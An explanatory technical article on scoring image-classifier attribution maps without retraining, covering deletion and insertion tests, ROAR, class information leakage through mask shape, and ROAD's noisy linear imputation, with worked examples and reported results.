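# Scoring feature attributions without retraining: ROAD, DiffID and the problem of distribution shift

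## Deletion and insertion tests, and why removed pixels can mislead the model

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a probability for each class in its training data. Its explanation is an attribution map, which gives each pixel a score meant to indicate how much that pixel mattered to the output. Researchers usually draw the map as a heatmap over the picture. Some methods compute it from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Others cover parts of the picture and record how the output changes. Different methods often give different maps for the same picture and model, and there is no known correct map to check them against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in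 *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we already knew which pixels mattered, we would not need to estimate it.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, fed a photograph of several sheep to ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and it reported a cow. Their attribution map for "cow" was brightest over a black sheep, and they suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. That diagnosis is useful if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually relied on. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, distinguish this from plausibility, which means that a map looks sensible. They note that an edge detector can produce a plausible map that has nothing to do with the classifier. Comparing a map with boxes that people draw around objects doesn't reliably measure faithfulness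 either. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map will highlight the road and score lower as a result.

The obvious alternative is to take the highlighted pixels away and check whether the model still reports a cow.

### Deletion, insertion and the area under the curve

A deletion test does this gradually:

1. Sort the pixels by their score in the attribution map, highest first.
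2. Run the untouched image through the model and record the output for the class in question, here "cow".
3. Replace the top-ranked few per cent of pixels with a fill, such as black or the mean colour, and record the output again.
4. Repeat with more pixels, and plot the output against the share removed.

This removal order is called MoRF, or "most relevant first", and a fast fall is evidence of a good map. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced MoRF together with the reverse order, LeRF, or "least relevant first". Under LeRF, a good map should produce a slow fall, since the early removals affect only pixels the model doesn't need. Samek and colleagues replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 blocks, which is 15.7% of the image.

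An insertion test starts from an empty canvas and adds the original pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. If the attribution map is good, the model's output rises quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues summarised both tests by the area under the curve (AUC) of model output against the share of pixels removed or inserted. A good map gives a low AUC for deletion and a high AUC for insertion.

Suppose that five measurements on the sheep photograph give these probabilities for "cow":

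| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, MoRF order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Output, LeRF order | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The rows agree at both ends because the order of removal makes no difference when no pixels or all pixels have been removed. The AUC is the total area of the strips between neighbouring points, and each strip's area is its width, 0.25, times the average of its two heights. For MoRF, the strip areas are 0.1625, 0.0688, 0.025 and 0.0088, which add up to about 0.265. For LeRF, the total is 0.66.

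In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) instead average the outputs after each removal and leave out the untouched image, which would give 0.155 for the same MoRF curve. The two conventions converge when there are many small steps, but AUCs from different papers may not be comparable.

### When insertion is deletion run backwards

If an image has ten pixels, inserting the three highest-ranked ones into a black canvas produces the same picture as blacking out the seven lowest-ranked ones in the full image. Both procedures leave three original pixels and seven black ones.

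Let *x* be an image of *d* pixels, *b* the fill, and *m* a mask with 1 for every pixel kept and 0 for every pixel removed. The altered image is *m* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *b*, where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Inserting the top *k* pixels and removing the other *d* − *k* both give a mask with 1 at the top *k* positions, so with the same *b* they give the same image. An insertion curve is therefore the LeRF deletion curve read from right to left. For the table, its values are 0.02, 0.54, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.90, with the same area of 0.66. Gevaert and colleagues state the equality for curves that run over all the pixels, and *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) uses the conversion to justify reporting only MoRF and LeRF.

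The condition about the fill often fails in practice. The formal definitions in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) give each test a fill of its own, and Petsiuk and colleagues used two different ones. For insertion they began with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because an oval region on a plain canvas can lead a classifier to report a balloon. For deletion they chose a constant colour, because a good classifier can usually make up for a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both choices are reasonable taken singly. But a gap between the two scores then mixes the effect of the ranking with the effect of the fill. (A random fill has a milder version of the problem, since the two images match only if the random draws do.)

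### Two reasons for the output to fall

If the output for "cow" drops sharply once a grey patch covers the black sheep, the model may have relied on those pixels, in which case the attribution map was right. Or the model may be responding badly to a flat, hard-edged patch in a photograph, which never occurred in its training data. The difference between the altered images and the training images is the distribution shift, and a deletion curve alone cannot separate its effect from that of lost evidence.

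Samek and colleagues wrote in 2015 that an ideal fill removes information without adding spurious structure or moving the image far from real data. They compared four fills on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. Blurring left the MoRF curve fairly flat, so the network could still classify the scenes. A constant fill, the average colour at each location, also failed to produce an abrupt fall. Two kinds of random colour noise opened a much wider gap between the MoRF and LeRF curves, which they considered a merit. But both curves fell more steeply under noise. Since the LeRF curve starts by removing the pixels that should matter least, its steeper fall seems to come partly from the noise itself.

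One response to distribution shift is to keep the altered images close to the original. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels.

An experiment by Wang and Wang suggests that a cap of this kind may not help much. They ran deletion tests, which they call pixel flipping, on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested six attribution methods and a control that removed pixels in random order. A random order contains no information about the model, so its curve should fall most slowly. But in the early part of the test, which is the part a 15% cap keeps, it fell quickly compared with the curves for the attribution maps. The anomaly faded only as the removed share grew, and it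 appeared with both a zero fill and a random-noise fill.

Three of the six methods (Gradient, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation) produce maps whose top pixels are scattered across the image. These always scored better than the other three, whose top pixels form connected patches. Removing scattered pixels leaves an image full of isolated specks, much as random removal does.

To separate the effect of the specks from that of the lost content, Wang and Wang took the *N* pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights smooth regions, and removed pixels at random from within that set. *N* ranged from 15,000 to 30,000 out of about 50,000. The output fell faster than when pixels were removed in Grad-CAM's order or at random from the whole image. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was greatest when about half of the *N* pixels had been removed, and it disappeared as removal approached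 all *N*, where the two masks are the same. Both the location of the pixels and their isolation therefore seem to matter, though Wang and Wang concede that they could not vary one while holding everything else fixed. Scattered removal may also destroy more real evidence, by damaging every part of the object at once.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on clean pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there, but the original network could not use it in that form. Training on the altered pictures recovered about 63 of the 76 percentage points lost. Distribution shift may not account for all 63, because the new networks may have learned to use evidence that the old one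 ignored. Still, the result makes it hard to interpret a deletion curve as a plain measure of lost evidence.

### Retraining, and the model that goes missing

Hooker and colleagues built a test on this result, ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain. For each attribution method they:

1. compute a map for every training image and every test image with the original model;
2. replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the mean colour;
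3. train a new model from random initial weights on the altered training images;
4. measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test images.

A steeper fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution map. A deletion test without retraining keeps the original weights throughout. With retraining, grey patches are a normal part of the training data, so they should no longer reduce accuracy just because they are unfamiliar.

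Without retraining, gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) all appeared to work, but none beat a random ranking under ROAR. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, clearly beat it.

Retraining takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets. Including a companion test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, this required 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each, or 2,700 training runs. Few groups have the computing power for anything similar. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) runs ROAR on eight methods at five removal levels, with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs. To limit computing, it uses CIFAR-10,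 a set of 32 × 32 pixel images, instead of ImageNet. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) limits its ROAR test to CIFAR-10 for the same reason.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but the main objection to ROAR is that it measures a different model from the one the map is supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels were either useless or redundant with information elsewhere in the image.

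The defence is weakest when features are redundant. If a classifier recognises sheep by their fleece alone, a faithful map highlights the fleece. But once the fleece is removed from every picture, a new network learns to recognise sheep by their legs. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because, in their view, it measures which pixels are informative in the data, whereas the methods under test are meant to show which pixels a particular model uses. They add that the outline of the filled region can itself reveal the class, a problem known as class information leakage.

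A small artificial experiment in the ROAR paper strengthens the objection more than Hooker and colleagues intended. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which carry information about the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With ROAR, which retrains the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features had been removed. They conclude that the test without retraining gave a misleading result.

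But their formula adds one shared source of noise to all 16 features. A least-squares model will generally give the 12 uninformative features some weight, because it can use them to subtract that noise from the other 4. Removing them breaks the subtraction, so accuracy fell quickly partly because the original model did rely on them. ROAR's result correctly reflected which features are informative, but arguably not which ones the original model used.

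Despite this, ROAR is still used. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe it as widely adopted, and researchers have more recently looked for ways to adapt a model to altered images while keeping it closer to the original model.

There are three ways to test the original model without training anything. The first is to fill the removed pixels in a way that makes the altered image less unusual. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, mention filling them with a generative model instead of setting them to grey. ROAD, the method of *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), uses a fill that takes much less computation. On CIFAR-10, its results with and without retraining agreed well enough for the paper to drop the retraining.

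The second option keeps a crude fill and takes the difference of two tests, in the hope that the fill harms both equally and the harm cancels. Samek and colleagues already had a score of this kind in 2015, the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, which is 0.66 − 0.265 = 0.395 for the table above. DiffID (2023) develops the idea. The harm cancels completely only if both masks disturb the image equally, and Wang and Wang's scattered pixels are a reason to doubt that they do. The third option combines the first two by taking the difference on carefully filled images, so there is less harm to cancel.

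## Why the shape of the removed region can reveal the class

ROAR trains a new network on images with grey patches, and that network can learn from the shape of the patches. Suppose the attribution maps for sheep pictures highlight the sheep. The removed region then has roughly the outline of a sheep, and after enough examples the network can learn to recognise the class from that outline alone, without using any of the remaining pixels. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the maps a poor score even though they picked out the right pixels.

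This is called class information leakage. Yao Rong and colleagues analyse it mathematically in the ROAD paper, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, and then look for it in real attribution maps.

### Information about the class, in bits

The analysis rests on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about something. For the class *C* it is

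*H*(*C*) = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of pictures in class *c* and the sum runs over all classes. If half the pictures show sheep and half show cows, the entropy is 1 bit. If 89% show sheep, it is about 0.5 bits, and if all of them do, it is 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If *H*(*C*|*X*) is the average uncertainty about the class that remains after we see the picture *X*, then

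*I*(*X*; *C*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C*|*X*).

With equal numbers of sheep and cows, this is 1 bit if the pictures always determine the class and 0 bits if they are unrelated to it.

ROAR reports accuracy, so the argument needs a link between accuracy and bits. For two equally common classes and the best possible classifier, Rong and colleagues use these bounds:

(1 + *I*)/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ *H*₂⁻¹(1 − *I*).

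Here *H*₂(*p*) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. Its inverse, *H*₂⁻¹, returns the *p* between 0.5 and 1 that has a given entropy. With 0.5 bits of information, the lower bound is 1.5/2, or 75%, and the upper bound is *H*₂⁻¹(0.5), or about 89%.

Both ends of that range can occur with 0.5 bits of information. If half the pictures reveal the class and the other half reveal nothing about it, the classifier gets the first half right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 75%. If every picture instead makes one class 89% likely and the other 11%, the classifier's accuracy is 89%.

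The accuracy bounds meet at 50% for 0 bits and at 100% for 1 bit. In between, more information usually means higher accuracy, but not always, because 0.6 bits guarantees only 80% while 0.5 bits allows up to 89%. A real network may also be less accurate than the best possible classifier. So the bounds justify reasoning about ROAR in bits, but they don't give an exact amount of information for a measured accuracy.

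### Separating the mask from the pixels

An altered image *X′* depends on the fill, the values of the surviving pixels, and the mask *M*, which determines where those pixels go. Either the pixel values or the mask can carry information about the class.

The chain rule of information theory lets us add up information in steps. What two things jointly reveal about the class equals what one of them reveals alone, plus what the other adds once we know the first. We can take *X′* and *M* in either order:

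*I*(*C*; *X′*, *M*) = *I*(*C*; *X′*) + *I*(*C*; *M*|*X′*)

*I*(*C*; *X′*, *M*) = *I*(*C*; *M*) + *I*(*C*; *X′*|*M*)

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. Rearranging gives

*I*(*C*; *X′*) = *I*(*C*; *X′*|*M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M*|*X′*).

Rong and colleagues reach the same identity by a slightly different route and name its four terms:

| Term | Name | Meaning |
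|---|---|---|
| *I*(*C*; *X′*) | Evaluation outcome | Everything the altered image reveals about the class, including through the outline of the hole |
| *I*(*C*; *X′*\|*M*) | Feature information | What the altered image adds if we already know the mask |
| *I*(*C*; *M*) | Mask information | What the mask reveals on its own |
| *I*(*C*; *M*\|*X′*) | Mitigator | What the mask would still add if we have already seen the altered image |

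The evaluation outcome limits how accurate a retrained model can be. Rong and colleagues want the test to measure only the feature information, but when the mask information is larger than the mitigator, the difference leaks into the outcome and raises it.

### An object on the left or the right

In their example, the class is the side of the picture that the object is on. Suppose both sides are equally common, the backgrounds are interchangeable, and the attribution map correctly highlights the object. Removing the highlighted pixels then removes the whole object and leaves only background.

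With a constant grey fill, the hole is on the left for one class and on the right for the other, so the mask information is 1 bit. The feature information is 0 because the background adds nothing once we know where the hole is. The mitigator is also 0 because the hole is already visible in the image. The result is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so a retrained model can reach 100% accuracy, which gives an ideal map the worst possible MoRF score.

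Now suppose we replace the grey with a fill that looks exactly like background. Nobody can find the hole, so the altered image reveals nothing about the class. Being told the mask would still settle it, so the mitigator is 1 bit and cancels the mask information. A fill that blends in perfectly in half the pictures and stands out in the rest falls halfway between:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
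|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Hidden in half the pictures | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| Hidden in every picture | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

The attribution map and the surviving pixels are identical in all three rows. Only the last row gives the map the score it deserves.

In LeRF order, leakage can raise a map's score instead of lowering it, because high accuracy now counts in the map's favour. Rong and colleagues describe a worthless map that leads the test to remove pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained model can identify the class from where the pixels are missing, so the map gets a perfect score.

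### Fills that expose the mask and fills that hide it

The constant fill in the example is what Rong and colleagues call an invertible imputation, meaning that we can recover both the mask and the surviving pixel values from the altered image. Filling with a colour that never occurs in real pictures is invertible because every pixel of that colour was removed and every other pixel is original. Filling with the exact mean colour of a dataset is nearly invertible, since few real pixels match it.

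If the altered image determines the mask, there is no uncertainty left about the mask, so *H*(*M*|*X′*) = 0. The mitigator can't be larger than this uncertainty, because learning something we already know adds no information. It must therefore be 0, and the identity becomes

evaluation outcome = feature information + mask information.

Nothing offsets the class information that leaks through the mask. Given the same feature information, a method whose masks are more typical of each class will therefore give the retrained model more information about the class.

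The alternative is minimally revealing imputation, which has two conditions. Within any one class, the altered image must tell us nothing about the mask: *I*(*X′*; *M*|*C*) = 0. Across all classes together, it must tell us almost nothing: *I*(*X′*; *M*) ≈ 0. To see why this helps, apply the chain rule again, this time to what the class and the altered image jointly reveal about the mask:

*I*(*C*; *M*) + *I*(*X′*; *M*|*C*) = *I*(*X′*; *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*|*X′*).

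Moving terms across gives

*I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M*|*X′*) = *I*(*X′*; *M*) − *I*(*X′*; *M*|*C*).

The left-hand side, mask information minus mitigator, is the part of the outcome that we want to remove. Under the two conditions, both terms on the right-hand side are approximately 0. The mask information and the mitigator therefore nearly cancel, and the outcome is approximately the feature information.

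The second condition is worded as "almost nothing" rather than "nothing" because, when the mask and the altered image both depend on the class, each gives a hint about the other, however good the fill is. For example, if a sheep's legs are still visible in the altered image, the mask was probably sheep-shaped.

The first condition also seems hard to meet exactly. Even among pictures of sheep, the remaining sky and grass suggest where the sheep was standing. Real fills can only approximate the ideal. ROAD's noisy linear imputation attempts this by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours.

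*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also describes the leak as mutual information between the mask and the class, but proposes minimising that information rather than hiding the mask.

Large mask information doesn't prove that the retrained model used the mask, because the pixels may carry the same information. Suppose the mask alone determines the class, and so do the surviving legs. The outcome is 1 bit because the legs are still there, but the feature information is 0 because the legs add nothing once the mask is known. The identity therefore assigns the whole bit to the mask, although the legs alone would have been enough.

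### A network that sees only masks

Rong and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to find out how much class information real masks contain. Calculating mutual information directly requires too much computation for data with so many dimensions, so they used the accuracy of a trained network as a proxy.

They started with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, which reached 84.5% accuracy on the full test images. They computed its attribution maps with eight methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three variants of each. They turned the maps into black-and-white masks and trained another ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without the images' pixel values.

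Guessing would give 10%. With masks from Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies (the SmoothGrad variant), the network reached almost 80%.

The second half of the test checked whether a constant fill leaves the mask visible. Rong and colleagues filled random sets of pixels with a fixed value and trained a network with three convolutional layers to label every pixel as original or filled. The network made almost no errors, so a constant fill is very close to invertible and the mitigator should be close to 0.

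Together, the two results show that a model retrained on constant-filled images could identify most of the objects from the mask alone. Rong and colleagues go further and conclude that the pixel values hardly matter to the evaluation. That seems too strong, because the remaining pixels may contain much of the same information.

The ROAD paper's results for the SmoothGrad variant suggest that the mask's shape reveals the class. With a constant fill and MoRF removal, retrained models scored 74.9% with 10% of the pixels removed and 65.2% with 90% removed. With noisy linear imputation, which makes the mask much harder to detect, they scored 69.7% and 60.4%. Hiding the mask lowered accuracy by between 5 and 8 percentage points across the removal levels tested. Some leakage probably remains with the better fill, so the full effect could be larger. But the retrained models still did far better than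 chance, and leakage may not be the only reason. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of ROAR's unexpectedly high accuracy to class evidence in pixels with negative scores, which MoRF removes last.

*Attribution Mask* (2021) used attribution maps to filter both the training and the test images of a dataset, then trained a new network from scratch on the filtered training images. The network scored 100% on the test set. The paper attributes this to removing irrelevant pixels, but leakage could produce the same score if the masks reveal the class.

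### How the class gets into the mask

The most obvious clue to the class is the object's outline, but the attribution map also depends on which class's output the method is explaining. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, in *Don't be fooled*, show that maps from widely used methods, including Grad-CAM, can leak information about the chosen class and make it look more likely than it is. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the maps explained the original network's predictions. A mask could therefore reveal the network's prediction as well as the object's shape, and a second network that recovered that prediction every time would match the original's 84.5% accuracy.

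The problem is most extreme when a second network, the selector, learns to choose the pixels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can encode the class in its choice of a single feature. For example, it could pick the top-left pixel for every sheep and the pixel next to it for every cow, even if neither pixel has anything to do with the animal. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, such selectors picked one black background pixel per image, and its position predicted the digit with more than 90% accuracy.

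Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of encoding. An explanation is encoding if the fact that it selected certain features helps to predict the label even after we know their values. They also prove that ROAR can give such an explanation a perfect score.

Their counterexample has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each an independent fair coin flip. If *c* is 1, the label equals *a* with probability 0.9. If *c* is 0, it equals *b* with probability 0.9. The explanation selects *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. If we know only that *a* = 1, we can predict the label with 70% accuracy. If we also know that the explanation selected *a*, we can infer that *c* is 1, which raises accuracy to 90% even though the explanation never includes *c*.

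After ROAR removes the selected input, the other two carry no information about the label, so the explanation gets the best possible score. A better fill wouldn't change this. All four terms of Rong and colleagues' identity are 0 here, because neither *c* alone nor the mask predicts the label. Encoding in this broader sense is a fault in the explanation, and ROAR can miss it even when no class information leaks into the altered image.

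### What changes when nobody retrains the model

In the left-or-right example, the retrained model had to learn that a hole on the left means one class and a hole on the right means the other. A model trained only on complete pictures has had no chance to learn this link.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this. With 10% of the pixels replaced by a constant, Rong and colleagues' retrained model scored 74.9% and the original ResNet-18 scored 44.1%. With 90% replaced, the retrained model scored 65.2% and the original scored 10.9%, barely better than guessing. The original model evidently couldn't make much use of the class information in the masks, and its accuracy dropped because of distribution shift.

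Holes that look like something the model has learned to recognise are an exception. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) took ImageNet pictures that a fixed ResNet-50 classified correctly and covered the main object with a mask that followed its outline exactly. As a control, they cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the covered area and colour about the same but destroyed the outline. They compared black and grey fills with their own technique, layer masking, which prevents the network from processing the covered region.

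For classes with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks, switching from the scrambled mask to the object-shaped one reduced accuracy much less with a black or grey fill than with layer masking. The network seems to have recognised some objects from their silhouettes. The fill colour may also have helped, as Balasubramanian and Feizi point out, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are usually grey.

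A removed region with a familiar shape can also lead a fixed model to the wrong class. Under a black fill, the same network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and scattered black squares can make a picture look like a crossword. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional networks, such as ResNets, seem to base some predictions on the pattern of missing regions instead of the remaining pixels. In those cases the mask affects the output without revealing the true class, so the error is an effect of distribution shift.

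The case for ROAD therefore depends on whether anyone retrains the model. A less visible fill mainly prevents a retrained model from learning the masks, while its main benefit for the original model is that the altered images are closer to the training data. Researchers don't always separate these benefits. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) cites leakage through the shape of the removed pixels as its reason for running ROAD on three ImageNet classifiers, although ROAD involves no retraining, so leakage should be a smaller problem than in ROAR.

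## How ROAD fills in removed pixels, and what its tests found

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, fills in removed pixels using noisy linear imputation, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. They needed a fill that blends in better than a constant colour, is fast enough to run on every image in a dataset, and has few settings, since any setting can change the result.

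On CIFAR-10, a pixel's correlation is 0.89 with the pixels directly beside, above or below it and 0.82 with its diagonal neighbours.

### One missing pixel, then two

The fill treats every missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12.

The weights add up to 1. A direct neighbour has twice the weight of a diagonal one because it is one step away on the pixel grid rather than two.

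Suppose this is part of a greyscale picture, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Middle row | 0.40 | *a* | *b* | 0.70 |
| Bottom row | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If only *a* is missing and *b* is 0.60, the direct neighbours of *a* add up to 2.0, and so do its diagonal neighbours. The estimate for *a* is 2.0/6 + 2.0/12 = 0.50.

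If *b* is missing too, neither pixel has a full set of known neighbours. The known neighbours of *a* contribute 0.40 and those of *b* contribute 0.50, which leaves two equations:

*a* = 0.40 + *b*/6

*b* = 0.50 + *a*/6

Putting the second into the first gives *a* = 0.40 + 0.0833 + *a*/36, so *a* is about 0.497 and *b* is about 0.583.

Larger holes are filled the same way, with one equation for each missing pixel. If half of a 32 × 32 image is missing, there are 512 equations with 512 unknowns. Each equation involves at most nine pixels, so more than 98% of the coefficients are zero, and standard software solves such a system quickly. Pixels at the edge of the picture have fewer neighbours, so the code released by Leemann (2022), one of the paper's two lead authors, scales up the remaining weights. For example, a corner pixel is set to 0.4 times each of its two direct neighbours plus 0.2 times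 its one diagonal neighbour.

The last step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each filled pixel, so *a* might end up as 0.58 instead of 0.497. The noise is meant to stop a model from learning the exact linear relation and using it to find the filled pixels. That makes sense when the model is retrained on the filled images, but ROAD doesn't retrain it. The default standard deviation is only 0.01 in both Leemann's code and Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations.

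ROAD estimates each removed pixel as an average, so before noise is added, no filled pixel can be brighter than the brightest surviving pixel or darker than the darkest. A large hole therefore becomes a smooth blend of the colours around its rim, without edges or texture. An isolated missing pixel still has all its neighbours, so its estimate is often close to the original value. Removing 10% of the pixels should do much less damage if they are scattered than if they form a patch. Wang and Wang found the reverse with a constant fill, so ROAD may replace one bias with its opposite. Song and colleagues also found that smoothing a finished map lowers ROAD accuracy in most comparisons, which suggests that the shape of the mask still matters.

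### Running the test

ROAD scores an attribution method as follows:

1. Compute a map for every test image with the original model.
2. Remove a fixed share of the pixels from each image, in MoRF or LeRF order.
3. Solve the equations for the missing pixels and add the noise.
4. Run the original model on the filled images and record its accuracy.

Rong and colleagues repeated this with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed. The deletion test in the sheep example followed the model's output for one picture. ROAD measures accuracy over a whole test set, so it evaluates an attribution method rather than a single map.

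In their main experiments, Rong and colleagues used the ResNet-18 and the eight attribution methods from the CIFAR-10 mask experiment. They ran every test with and without retraining, in both removal orders, and averaged five runs. The three variants of Integrated Gradients and of Guided Backpropagation combine the maps from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

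Scoring Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same graphics card, so ROAD needed less than 1% of the time. A test with a constant fill and no retraining took 18 seconds, so solving the equations adds little time.

### Do the rankings agree?

Rong and colleagues checked whether the faster test's results were meaningful by ranking the eight methods from best to worst under different versions of the test and computing the rank correlation between the rankings. Two rankings that differ only by swapping two adjacent methods have a correlation of 0.98.

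The improvement is clearest in the Integrated Gradients family. With retraining and a constant fill, SmoothGrad ranked last of the four methods in MoRF order and first in LeRF order. With the linear fill, both orders gave the same ranking: SmoothGrad, plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad.

They repeated the experiments on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of 101 kinds of dish, with a ResNet-50 that reached 81.67% accuracy. This required training over 1,000 models. On both datasets they also tried a fill produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that learns to paint in missing pixels. These are the rank correlations:

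| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, GAN | Food-101, constant | Food-101, linear | Food-101, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| MoRF and LeRF, retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Retraining and no retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Retraining and no retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

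The bottom two rows are the evidence for skipping retraining. With a constant fill, the original model and the retrained models give almost unrelated rankings of the attribution methods. With the linear fill, the correlation between the rankings is at least 0.81 on both datasets. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer worthwhile, because the quicker test without it gives nearly the same ranking.

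In the top row, which describes ROAD itself, the linear fill raised the agreement between MoRF and LeRF from 0.01 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03 on Food-101. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and say in the main text that the Food-101 results support those from CIFAR-10. I think most readers would want to see the −0.03 before accepting that ROAD is consistent across removal orders.

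Their explanation is that the accuracy curves for Food-101 lie close together, so a small difference can change the ranking. That may well be right, but it would also mean that ROAD can barely tell the eight methods apart on this dataset. They add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because one method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones. This is also reasonable, but it weakens the CIFAR-10 result, because if the two orders measure different things, closer agreement between them doesn't show that either has become more accurate.

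*H-Sets* (2026) runs ROAD only in MoRF order, on the grounds that the original paper found the same results for both orders, but the correlations of 0.58 and −0.03 don't support that.

### What a gap of 22 points can show

Two tests can produce similar rankings from very different accuracies. These are the CIFAR-10 figures for SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, with half the pixels removed in MoRF order:

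| Fill | Retrained model | Original model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 74.95% | 14.67% | 60.28 |
| Linear | 67.52% | 45.63% | 21.89 |
| GAN | 70.72% | 66.55% | 4.17 |

The 21.89 points may include more than the distribution shift that remains with ROAD's fill. As with ROAR, the retrained network may have learned to use evidence that the original did not. If the map correctly identified the pixels the original model relied on, removing them should reduce its performance more than that of a network that could learn to use other evidence. Part of the gap would then be evidence that the map is accurate. The retrained network may also still be using some information from the shape of the mask. The experiment can't separate these effects from distribution shift.

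Comparing the three fills for the original model is more informative, because the same pixels are missing each time and none of the fills has access to their values. The model's accuracy rises from 14.67% to 45.63% with the linear fill and 66.55% with the GAN fill, and this rise can't come from recovering what those pixels contained. About 21 points of the accuracy lost under the linear fill were therefore avoidable without restoring any of the removed information.

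Even so, 66.55% may not be the right answer, because a GAN that has learned what dogs look like might infer a dog from its legs and paint in a plausible head. The classifier could then recognise the painted head, and its accuracy would stay high even if it had relied on the real head.

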